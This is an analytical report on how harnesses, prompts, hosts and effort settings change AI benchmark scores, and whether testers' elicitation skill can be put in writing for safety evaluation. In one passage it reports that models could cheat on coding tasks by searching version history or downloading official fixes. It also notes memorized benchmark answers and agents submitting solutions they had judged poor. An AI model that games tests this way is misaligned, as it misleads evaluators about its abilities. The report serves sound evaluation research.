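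Even a very precise comparison of GPQA scores would be weak evidence about tacit skill, because the test gives a skilled tester little to do. The questions and the four possible answers are fixed. The tester writes a short prompt around them and chooses settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. It saw a similar spread when it repeated the test without changing anything. The tester also has no long transcript to diagnose and no tools to add, so an experienced tester and a novice should get about the same result.

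Better elicitation also has less room to raise scores on GPQA Diamond each year. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it launched in September 2026, reports a score of 96.0%, so better elicitation could add at most 4 points.

### Why scores differ more when the model has to act

Testers make many more choices on an agentic benchmark, where the model uses tools and works through each task in many steps. One example is SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks. In each task, the model must fix a problem in a real Python project, and the project's own automated tests check the fix. Epoch AI reports that changing only the harness shifts the score on this benchmark by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking.

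Epoch traces other score differences to how the tester connects to the model. OpenAI reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified rise by up to 3% when testers use its newer programming interface instead of the older one that most companies support. MiniMax, another developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and the older one on tau-bench, which simulates customer service.

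Several companies host open models, and Epoch found that some hosts cut answers short or returned errors that counted as failures. One host never received the setting for reasoning effort, so the model scored the same at all three levels. Epoch considers bugs and instability at the host the biggest source of evaluation errors.

Once somebody has found one of these problems, a manual can describe it in one line, but at first the tester sees only a lower score.

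Outside testers often learn that something is wrong with their test by comparing their score with the developer's published one. Epoch AI describes testers experimenting at length with different hosts to replicate scores they already know. If the developer reported 76%, a team that gets 60% looks for a bug and stops looking once it gets 75%. The developer's score thus guides testers somewhat as a very short written protocol would. This makes published pairs of scores less independent than they look, and they may understate how much the teams' results would differ if the outsiders didn't know the developer's score. Someone testing an unreleased model for dangerous abilities may have no such score for comparison.

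Outside testers can also get higher scores from a model without working alongside the developer's staff. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch made a major upgrade to its set-up for the benchmark on 12 February 2026, and key models scored significantly higher when it retested them. The new set-up has a command line and two editing tools, one in the style of Anthropic's and one in the style of OpenAI's, both of which follow public specifications. Its prompt is close to one that the benchmark's creators use.

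Epoch's earlier scores had evidently been too low, and at least part of the fix came from published material. It is unclear how much, because Epoch changed the harness, the environments and the token limits at the same time. Its staff had also had more practice by then, and people acquire tacit skill through practice.

Teams also don't always run the same tasks, but we can at least put a limit on this effect. Epoch AI uses 484 of the 500 tasks because the other 16 don't run reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. If a model solved every task that Epoch keeps and none of the 16 it drops, its score would change by 3.2 points. Epoch checked the effect on published results for GPT-5 Mini and found a difference of 0.1 points.

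A more serious problem is that models can do better on some of the tasks by remembering them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all the leading models the company probed could reproduce details of some tasks or their official fixes from memory. It also describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed. The audit found material flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. Many had tests that reject correct solutions.

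Both teams are testing a model with the same training, so memorization doesn't create a gap in scores by itself, but one team's prompt might happen to trigger more recall than the other's. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it had judged almost impossible. A team whose harness brought out more of these solutions would look better at elicitation, even though it was eliciting memorized answers.

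### The developer's harness in outside hands

The most informative pairs of scores come from an outside team that ran the same models in both a plain harness and the developer's own. For *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, tested models on 731 coding tasks in four programming languages. Its standard harness, Terminus-2, gives every model only a command line. CAIS then reran three OpenAI models in Codex, OpenAI's own coding software, to see whether it could reproduce the scores OpenAI had reported.

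| Model | CAIS, plain harness (%) | CAIS, Codex (%) | Developer's report (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | not run | 53.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4 | not run | 51.6 |

For GPT-5.4, the gap between the score with the plain harness and the score OpenAI reports is 7.2 points, and switching to Codex closes 4.2 of them, or 58%. The switch closes 77% of a 16-point gap for the mini model and 98% of a 15-point gap for the nano model. The remaining gaps are 3.0, 3.7 and 0.3 points. If each score comes from one run, the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to about 2.6 points, so none of the remaining gaps is clearly above zero.

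Most of the gap between CAIS's and OpenAI's scores therefore came from software that CAIS could install without OpenAI's help. If Codex counts as a protocol, these percentages are codified shares, and they are high. But Codex is a finished product, and OpenAI's engineers may have needed a great deal of tacit skill to build it. Based on this result, a regulator should ask for the developer's harness, but the result doesn't show whether outsiders could have done as well without it.

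The Claude models did not need such help. Anthropic reports 53.4% for Opus 4.6, and CAIS got 56.7% in the plain harness. CAIS's score is 3.3 points higher, which could be noise but is not a developer advantage. One possible reason for the contrast is that OpenAI's models learned during post-training to work with tools like those in Codex, and do worse with only a command line. If so, part of OpenAI's advantage comes from the match between the model and the harness, not from its staff's skill at running tests.

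CAIS also had to stop the models from cheating. In a plain harness, a model could search the project's version history for the official fix or download the corrected code from GitHub, so CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub. A developer who left either route open would get a higher score for reasons unrelated to elicitation skill, which could explain some of the remaining 3 points.

### When the two teams have different models

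The best-known disagreement between a developer and an outside tester is now mostly of historical interest. It concerned FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch created with funding from OpenAI. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve about 25% of them. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and found that it solved about 10%.

At least three things besides the change of team could help explain the 15-point gap. OpenAI had tested the model on an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a later set of 290. OpenAI may also have let the model use more computing power on each problem, or put it in a better harness. The model itself was also different. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested an early version of o3 on its own puzzles, said that the public model was tuned for chat and product use, and that every released version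 used less computing power than the one it had tested.

The published figures don't show how much each of these causes contributed to the 15-point difference. The two teams tested different models, so the difference was not an elicitation gap. An Epoch researcher who had spent a year at OpenAI learning to test models might still have got 10% from the public version.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports a similar case that spring, in which Meta admitted to promoting scores from a version of a model that differed from the one it gave developers. Outside testers are also not always independent of the companies whose models they test. The same article says Epoch had drawn criticism for disclosing OpenAI's funding only after OpenAI announced o3.

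### Scores from rival companies

A rival developer's score would be particularly useful. Staff at Anthropic, for example, have years of experience with large models but no inside knowledge of OpenAI's latest one. If they could match OpenAI's score on it while testers outside the industry could not, that would suggest a general skill that people learn by working at a developer. If they also fell short, secrets or access would better explain OpenAI's higher score. Launch announcements seem to include many such scores, because companies like to print their competitors' results beside their own, but a company can print a score without having run the test.

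Terminal-Bench 4.0 is a set of 66 tasks that a model carries out on a command line. OpenAI reports a score of 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra. Snorkel AI, a company that supports the benchmark, publishes a leaderboard in *Terminal-Bench 4.0* that lists Astra running in Codex at 58.2%, plus or minus 2.8 points. The leaderboard score appears to replicate OpenAI's almost exactly.

The two sources probably draw on many of the same runs, in which case their close agreement is not evidence about the two teams' skill. Every percentage on the leaderboard fits five attempts at each of the 66 tasks, or 330 attempts in total. On that assumption, Astra succeeded 191 times in one source and 192 times in the other. For three other models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash), the two sources give exactly the same percentages, although the leaderboard's margins for them are more than 3 points. Separate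 runs would hardly ever agree so closely. A competitor's table that gives Astra 57.9% may also be repeating OpenAI's figure.

Scores on an earlier version of the benchmark do seem to differ depending on who reports them. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) charts the scores that OpenAI reported for Anthropic's models alongside Anthropic's own. OpenAI's figure is lower each time: 84.3 against 88.0 for Claude Mythos 5, 78.9 against 82.7 for Claude Opus 4.8, and 83.4 against 84.3 for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic used mini-SWE-agent, a simple harness that outside testers also use, so private software does not explain its higher scores.

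But OpenAI's figure for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 70.7, matches the one on Terminal-Bench's own leaderboard, where a member of the benchmark's team ran the tests. OpenAI may well have taken its figures for competitors from that leaderboard. If so, the chart compares Anthropic's testing with the benchmark team's, not OpenAI's.

OpenAI says it ran the Claude models itself on HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark. According to its note on method, Anthropic's systems refused some of the questions put to Fable 5.1, and OpenAI used answers from Claude Opus 5 instead. The score it reports for Fable 5.1 therefore partly reflects Opus 5's answers. Anthropic's staff might be able to switch such refusals off, which would be a difference in access rather than skill.

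Rivals also have little reason to try hard, because raising a competitor's score makes their own product look worse. A low score from a rival is therefore weak evidence, but a score that matched or beat the developer's would be informative if the rival actually ran the test.

### Best runs against standard runs

Developers and outsiders usually have different aims when they run a benchmark, and this affects nearly every pair of published scores. OpenAI notes under its results for Astra that "evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort". It tries several effort levels, which set how much the model reasons before answering, and reports the highest score.

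Picking the highest of several scores produces a gap even between equally skilled teams. Suppose a model's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, and a developer runs it once at each of five equally good effort levels. The best of the five scores will on average be 2.3 points above the model's real level, while an outside team's single run will on average match that level. The difference looks like an elicitation gap but comes entirely from luck. In the GPQA comparison, the difference was smaller than 2.3 points for six of the seven developers' own scores, and the gap that remained between CAIS and OpenAI for GPT-5.4 was not much larger.

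If one effort level really is better, choosing it is good elicitation, and the developer can pass it on by naming the level. To tell whether a level is better or just had a lucky run, a developer could choose the level using half of the tasks and report its score on the other half, where luck on the first half gives no advantage.

Outside testers mostly want to compare models, so they test every model the same way. Epoch AI uses consistent settings across models, and CAIS chose a uniform harness over the developers' own for fairness. The SWE-bench team does the same on its leaderboard. Willison (2026), in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*, welcomed the leaderboard's new results because they did not come from the models' developers.

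*Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), by Vals AI, another independent tester, reports a score of 85.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Terminus 2, the plain harness that CAIS used. R&D World gives OpenAI's figure as 88.8%. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so the difference is fewer than three tasks. It could come from the harness, OpenAI choosing its best effort level, luck, or skill.

Epoch AI notes that adapting the harness to each model makes comparisons between models difficult and risks tuning the harness to the test, but acknowledges that anyone who wants to know the most a model can do needs to run it in a leading product such as Claude Code. Most of the outside scores above come from teams that chose not to adapt the harness to each model. The gap between their scores and the developers' is therefore partly due to a difference in effort, and it can't show what these teams would achieve if they tried as hard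 as they could.

For FrontierCode, a benchmark that tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's code, OpenAI gave Astra extra instructions, such as to avoid needless test files and to read nearby code before changing anything. OpenAI published the full paragraph of instructions in its announcement and said it had not optimised them for the benchmark. An outside team with access to the tasks could run Astra with and without these instructions to measure how much they change its score.

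## Experiments that change the harness and keep the model

An experimenter can change only the harness, keeping the model and tasks the same, instead of comparing published scores. This shows how many points the change adds or subtracts, and the person who made it can report how many words it takes to explain to someone else. The most complete example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games.

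### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that makes AI benchmarks, introduced the games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows the player a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting. A game has at least six levels. The later levels require the player to combine what it learned in earlier ones, so a model that works out on level 2 what a block does still needs to know it on level 5.

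A model earns points for finishing a level in few actions. If a good human tester takes h actions and the model takes a, the level scores (h/a)², up to 115%. A model that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the total can't exceed 100%. There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private games that ARC Prize uses for its official scores, and 55 private games for a competition.

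The official harness was deliberately bare. It sent the model each new frame as text, accepted one action in return, and offered no tools. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) points out two less visible features. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, the working it writes before its visible reply, but kept its moves and the short notes in its replies. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the conversation could hold at most 42 frames.

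### Two settings

Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, who wrote OpenAI's account, say the low scores puzzled the company. GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten a Pokémon game and solved an open problem in mathematics, yet its official score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.8%. When they read some of its attempts, the model at first seemed not very bright. It spent a long time on each action and made little progress. Then they noticed that it had to work out the game again on every turn.

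The rebuilt harness used OpenAI's Responses API, a newer programming interface than the one many testers use, and changed two settings. The first sent the model's earlier reasoning back to it with each new request. The second, called compaction, replaced old turns with a summary when the conversation grew too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

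The official 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, so the right baseline for the 38.3% is 13.3%. The score therefore roughly tripled, rather than rising almost fivefold as a comparison with 7.8% would suggest.

OpenAI tested its own model on games that anyone can study, and it reports only the combined effect of the two changes. These would be serious weaknesses if nobody else had repeated the experiment.

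### An outside body runs both harnesses

ARC Prize repeated it with a newer OpenAI model on the semi-private games, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness gives the model back its earlier reasoning, which ARC Prize can't read, and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort.

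| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The harnesses' best scores are 62.7% and 99.9%. At matched effort, they differ by 36 points at the top of the table and by as much as 80 points at low effort. Extra computing doesn't explain the difference, because the better harness was cheaper in every row.

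Oddly, Astra scored 35.2% in the Standard harness with no private reasoning, twice its score at low effort. Perhaps a model that can't reason in private does its thinking in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. The high score could also be partly luck, since ARC Prize runs each test only once.

We don't have a score from OpenAI's own staff on the semi-private games, but scores stop at 100%, so they could have beaten ARC Prize by at most 0.1 points. The codified share is therefore close to 1 for this model and these games. But as when CAIS used Codex, part of what ARC Prize received was a finished product, because OpenAI's engineers had already built compaction and the storage of reasoning.

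### Tacit, secret or unnoticed

OpenAI condenses what it learned into three lines of advice for people who want the best performance from its models:

- use the Responses API, not the older Chat Completions API
- retain reasoning
- use compaction

People can follow these instructions without an apprenticeship, so the know-how was not tacit by the time OpenAI published it. It was hardly secret before that either, since both settings belonged to an interface that OpenAI sold to the public, and OpenAI had good reason to want testers to use them.

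"Unnoticed" fits better, because ARC Prize's staff had studied the logs closely. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, they downloaded the moves and reasoning from every public game the two models had played to find out how they failed. OpenAI says this analysis inspired its own closer look. Both teams read similar transcripts, but only OpenAI traced much of the trouble to the harness.

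There is some evidence that OpenAI's staff had a trained eye. They write that it wasn't the first time a surprisingly low public score had turned out to come from a harness that dropped reasoning, and people who have met a fault before recognise it sooner. But the staff also knew that OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, a fact that can be stated in one sentence but that outsiders may not have had in mind. They also had a motive, because a developer with a disappointing score has more reason to look for a fault in the test than the body that runs it.

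Outsiders had also discovered independently that memory mattered. By the spring of 2026, months before OpenAI's post, researchers at Duke University had built a harness that greatly helped Claude Opus 4.6 on some of the games. In August, *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reported that an agent running on GPT-5.6 had won all 183 levels of the public games, where OpenAI's staff had reported 38.3%. Bedi's project is a different test because it lets agents learn from manuals that other agents have written, and OpenAI wasn't trying for the highest possible score. Still, it is hard to argue from ARC-AGI-3 that only people trained at the developer could have found the model's limits.

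After July 2026, a checklist for testers could include the question "Does the harness return the model's earlier reasoning?" It is much less clear whether a checklist could have included it before anyone had met the problem. A tester who finds the next such fault without being told where to look will show the skill that the tacit explanation describes. One success by one team isn't enough to show that insiders are better at it.

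### Why ARC Prize kept the harness plain

Calling the problem unnoticed is also a little unfair to ARC Prize, which had chosen a bare harness on purpose. It wants to know how a model handles a task nobody prepared it for, just as human testers start without a briefing. In its view, scores from a harness tailored to the games partly measure the intelligence of the harness's designers.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports an experiment with harnesses that researchers built while looking at three of the public games. ARC Prize then tried the harnesses on all the public games. On a variant of one game, the Duke harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On another game, the same model scored 0% with and without the harness. A harness can encode a strategy that helps on some games but not others.

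The other reason was fairness between companies. When OpenAI published its result, ARC Prize replied that official scores leave out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder, an AI news site. After testing Astra, ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of score, labelled separately. The blog Noqta reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, rules out harnesses built to beat the benchmark but allows general settings open to every customer.

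A plain harness suits comparisons between models but not safety testing, because it can understate what a model can do. Astra's best scores with different harnesses were 37 points apart.

### Which part of the harness mattered

The step from Standard to Provider Adapter changes several things at once. In *When the harness decides success*, Lencevicius (2026) tested these changes separately by starting from the Standard harness and changing one component at a time, using Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games.

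| Old turns | Prompt invites notes | Earlier reasoning returned | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2 |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1 |
| Summarised | No | No | 36.3 |
| Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8 |

Summarising old turns instead of dropping them closes 54 of the 63 points (86%) between the Standard harness in the first row and the Provider Adapter in the last. This requires no special access to the model's reasoning, so any outside team could have done it. Removing the one-sentence invitation to take notes from the prompt lowers the score by 27 points, and then returning the model's reasoning to it raises the score by 36.

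These figures are much less reliable than they look. Each is an average of four games, with one run per game. When Lencevicius repeated one run, the score was 18 instead of 58. He also replaced one run after seeing how it ended, because its summaries had come back empty. Counting the original run lowers the share of the gap due to returning the reasoning from 57% to 35%. And he picked games on which the Provider Adapter was already known to help.

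His second experiment gives stronger evidence. He wrote short artificial tasks in which the model sees a fact early and later needs it to choose among ten options. In one version, the model can look the fact up again, and in the other it can't. He ran GPT-6 Luna, a cheap OpenAI model, with a harness that dropped old turns. It succeeded in all 200 tasks where it could look the fact up and in 15 of 200 where it couldn't, which is about what guessing would give. When the harness kept the full history, it succeeded every time. Similarly, a small Anthropic model succeeded in 200 tasks where it could look the fact up and in none where it couldn't.

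The model failed, as expected, when the harness had removed the fact it needed, but the more useful finding is that the same harness did little harm when the model could look again. This gives testers a rule that dropping old turns is dangerous when a task depends on something the model saw once or worked out for itself. Testers can use this rule to predict when trouble will occur, which they can't do with advice like "use compaction", so it should carry over to models and tasks that its author never saw. Some apparently tacit skill with harnesses may consist of similar rules that nobody has yet tested and written down.

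Some faults still appear only when somebody runs the harness. Gemini returned empty summaries because it had used its entire limit of 8,192 tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word) on reasoning before writing any summary. Raising the limit fixed this.

### A score of 99.95% on other games

Several companies have since claimed near-perfect scores for models that do badly in the official harness. In *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Strands Agents, which makes a toolkit for building AI agents, reports scoring 99.95% with Claude Opus 5 in its own harness. It compares this with the model's official score of 30.16%.

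The two figures come from different sets of games. Strands mentions 25 games, the size of the public set. The official score comes from the 55 semi-private games, since ARC Prize never puts public scores on its official leaderboard. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* gives the official score as 30.2% and compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol's semi-private score of 7.8%.

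It is unclear which way this biases the comparison. The paper that introduced the benchmark describes the public games as materially easier, but in its current testing policy ARC Prize describes them as harder than the semi-private ones and expects lower scores on them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's description, but that is only one model.

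The mismatch probably doesn't account for most of the difference. The testing policy treats public and semi-private scores as consistent if they are within 15 points of each other. Even if Opus 5 had scored 15 points higher on the public games, it would have reached about 45%, still 55 points behind Strands. A worse problem is that anyone can study the public games before building a harness. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3* repeats ARC Prize's warning that people can tune systems to these games. ARC Prize has released a "harness" that scores 100% on the public set by replaying human moves. NVIDIA claims that its own agent system raised the same model's score from 30% to 100%, and that 30% also looks like the official figure.

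Strands also changed far more than two settings. Its harness gives the model a command line, file tools and a full log of the game, and the model wrote 734 scripts across the 25 games. Human testers had none of these. This is good elicitation for finding out what a model can do with ordinary software, but the "same model" comparison is between a model with a computer and one with only a short memory.

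The log comes from the Duke researchers, whose own experiment is better controlled. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an ordinary coding agent that already has a command line and adds a complete record of every move and every board, which the agent can search with code. On the same public games and with the same models, the log raised scores by 16 to 21 points.

The prompt used by Fox and colleagues is about 30 lines long. A rival harness for GPT-5.5 has a prompt of around 600 lines, which tells the model to write and keep updating a simulation of the game. It scored 45.1%, against 41.2% for Fox and colleagues, and used nearly six times as many tokens. So a prompt that fits on a single page provides most of the benefit. Strands then built the shorter prompt into its own product, and its post mentions the published research but no contact with the researchers.

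### When the developer's harness doesn't help

On ARC-AGI-3, the developer's way of running the model worked far better than the plain one. In February 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do on their own, compared its general harnesses with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had tuned to their own models. METR found no such advantage for the tuned harnesses on its tasks, which are largely software work.

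METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, where several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them.

METR used a bootstrap to test whether the differences could be due to luck. It drew many new data sets at random from the real results, with replacement, so a result could appear more than once or not at all, and counted how often the developer's harness had the longer time horizon. Claude Code had the longer horizon in 50.7% of these samples and Codex in 14.5%. Two equally good harnesses would each have the longer horizon about half the time on average, and by the usual standard a difference is significant only if the share is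 below 2.5% or above 97.5%. Codex did somewhat worse than Triframe, but the difference was not significant.

A result of 50.7% doesn't show that the two harnesses are equally good. It would also come out near 50% if the measurements were too noisy to separate them. METR's conclusion is more modest, that the specialised harnesses don't make a huge difference. It adds several reservations:

- The developers' harnesses might need more tokens. METR gave Claude Code four times as many and the time horizon barely changed.
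- OpenAI also had a version of GPT-5 trained for Codex, which might have used it better.
- METR's connections to both products were rough, and a prompt telling the model not to give up early might have helped.

The transcripts suggest another reason. Claude Code and Codex are designed for people who check on the work, while METR's agents run unattended. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more, though there was no user to answer. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes finished its to-do list, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

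METR also had an advantage. Its early measurements suggested that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, and it used those harnesses for them. Each developer's product therefore competed with whichever of METR's two harnesses looked better for that model. Matching the harness to the model is ordinary good elicitation, and METR's staff did it from outside the companies.

Lencevicius's rule may explain why the same kind of harness change has a large effect on some tasks and little effect on others. In a programming task, the model can go back to the files when it needs them, whereas in ARC-AGI-3 it has to remember what it worked out. But CAIS found large gains from Codex on coding tasks with later OpenAI models, so the type of task can't fully explain the difference.

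An older experiment measured the gain from post-training, a part of elicitation that outsiders could not do at all. In March 2024, METR tested successive versions of GPT-4 on 195 fairly easy tasks. The raw model, before any post-training, solved 5%. OpenAI's version of June 2023 solved 30% in the same basic harness. METR's staff then gave the agent better prompts and tools, and had it generate eight possible actions at each step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, picked the best. These changes raised the score to 38%, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

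OpenAI's contribution was three times as large, but it came from post-training that METR didn't have the access to do. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which offered one method. The difference between 25 points and 8 therefore mainly reflects access, and is weak evidence of whose staff were better at elicitation. The 25 points may also overstate OpenAI's contribution, because METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model. Two public harnesses of the time, AutoGPT and a LangChain version of ReAct, did worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so adding software can also lower a score.

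### The same harness with different models

If one harness were best for every model, people could choose a harness by looking it up in a manual. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, in *Just a Wrapper?*, looked for such a pattern in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on a range of benchmarks. Most of the models ran in both a general harness and one built for the benchmark.

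On a benchmark of scientific programming, the specialised harness made all the models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, switching to the specialised harness made about as many models worse as it improved.

They measured the reshuffling with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. For the two harnesses on GAIA, τ was 0.17. The chance that two models keep their order is (1 + τ)/2, or about 58%, compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. On another benchmark, CORE-Bench Hard, the ranking in Claude Code was closer to the reverse of the ranking in the benchmark's own harness.

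Noise would also produce a low τ. If several models are nearly equal, chance can reorder them even when the harness affects them all equally. The CORE-Bench comparison also probably includes few models, since the leaderboard's Claude Code results are for Claude models. Gundlach and colleagues describe their work as a first pass, and Claude did the analysis under their guidance.

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran an experiment on the same benchmark, testing five models in three harnesses on 139 questions, with three attempts at each. He registered his predictions beforehand. The first harness was ReAct. The second split the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out.

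Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% on the harder questions in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, after Starace removed attempts spoiled by a software fault. This 28-point gap is the main result, but different tools may explain part of it. ReAct had a web browser where the other two harnesses had a search tool, and it had no text editor. Opus gained about as much from the third harness as from the second, as one would expect if the tools were responsible.

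The second and third harnesses had identical tools, so comparing them avoids this problem. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% when it planned first and 75.2% with the other harness. On the easier questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 22.6% when it planned first, which was clearly the worst of its three results and 23 points below its best. A tester who had learned from testing Gemini that models should plan before they act would have badly underestimated Haiku. The models' private reasoning was switched off in all of these tests, and the pattern could change with it on.

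### Where judgement could come in

Jo and Wilson's equation gives each influence on a score its own term. The results above mean that the term for the harness depends on the model and the kind of task. Two parts of a harness may also affect each other. A harness with five optional parts has 32 versions, so testing every version on every new model is expensive. ARC Prize's table for Astra has only two harnesses and six effort levels, and the runs in it cost about $360,000 at list prices.

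An experienced tester could be more useful than any manual in deciding which few combinations to try. Someone who has watched dozens of models fail may have a good sense of which models will lose track of a plan and which can't make progress without one. That sense may be tacit. The developer's staff have an advantage because they know what the company trained the model on and have used it for longer. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that a company can also train a model inside its own harness and adjust the two to each other. Outsiders couldn't copy that however skilled they were, so it should be classed as a difference in access.

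The same results could also mean that choosing a harness takes little judgement. For testers who want the most a model can do, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several harnesses and taking the best result, which takes money but no insight. The winner then needs a second run on fresh tasks to correct for luck. Rules like the one about facts the model can't look up again would narrow the choice further. Nobody has shown that experienced testers can predict which harness will suit a model.

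Starace expected that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness, that the planner, actor and rater would beat ReAct on the harder questions, and that planning first would help with tasks that involve reading files. The prediction about harder questions held only for the Anthropic models, and the other two failed. This is a slight reason for caution about expert predictions, since he is one person and was predicting general patterns, not the behavior of a model he had worked with for months. A larger test could use the same method by having developer staff and outside testers each write down which harness they expect to perform best before anyone runs them. A third group could do the same with only a written guide.

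## How much of the gap written protocols close

OpenAI's three lines of advice on ARC-AGI-3 gave testers a fix that someone had already found. A general guide to elicitation has the harder task of helping testers find problems its writers never saw. Several testing bodies have published such guides, but there is very little evidence on whether following one raises a team's scores. The most relevant measurements come from studies with other aims.

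### What the guides cover

AISI wrote its checklist so that its teams would run elicitation experiments the same way. Much of it is ordinary experimental practice. Testers choose a baseline and a type of analysis, run a pilot study, and make sure the answers don't leak into the material they practise on. They report both successful and failed ideas, so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. Another part, on "elicitation craftsmanship", covers finding and fixing egregious failures, checking that the model uses its tools properly, and trying every prompting technique that might help.

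The checklist does not cover what AISI calls the "more intuitive or creative aspects of elicitation". AISI leaves these to evolving norms in its community of practice, with a working group coordinating the effort. The omission could mean that these aspects are tacit or only that nobody has written them down yet, particularly as AISI says current methods transfer poorly between models and tasks. AISI's account gives no scores for teams working with and without the checklist, so it can't be used to calculate how much of the gap the checklist closes.

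An earlier account, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, turns another judgement, how much effort to spend, into a rule. Testers start with automated tests, which take a few days. If the results are worrying, they spend one to two weeks on further work, including elicitation tailored to the model, and several weeks in the most serious cases. The rule can fail because a badly elicited model may not look worrying in the first round and so never get the second. The institute lists such false negatives among its open questions. It also admitted that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit a model's full capabilities.

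The newest guide is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote for outside testers, including new ones. The network links government testing bodies in nine countries and the European Union. The guide recommends that testers who refine a prompt over several runs record each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. It does not cover tests of agents, where elicitation gives testers the most choices, though it says many of its practices apply to those tests too. For agent tests, it refers readers to other documents, including one by METR.

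### Sorting failures by METR's rules

METR's guidelines, from 2024, try to write down the diagnosis itself. Testers first improve the agent on a set of practice tasks, then run it on separate test tasks, and they sort its failures into three kinds:

- spurious failures, which are easy to fix on any task and reveal little about the model's ability
- real failures, which have no obvious fix
- tradeoffs, where an easy fix for one task might do harm on another

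One example of a spurious failure comes from METR's agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which sometimes filled a command with so many blank characters that the run broke. A tester can add a few lines of code to catch this. If the fault still appears on the test tasks, the guidelines allow the tester to repair it and rerun the task, repair it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success.

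A real failure might involve an agent that misunderstands how the cipher it is trying to break scrambles its input. The tester makes a serious effort to fix this on the practice tasks, with better tools or further training. If the agent still misunderstands the cipher on the test tasks, the run counts as a failure, because correcting it there would mean doing the model's reasoning for it.

When an agent runs out of tokens because it checks every step too carefully, the failure involves a tradeoff. Telling the agent to hurry would fix this run but might cause careless mistakes elsewhere. The tester can patch the failure during the test, as if it were spurious, or look for a reasonable remedy on the practice tasks and then accept whatever failures remain.

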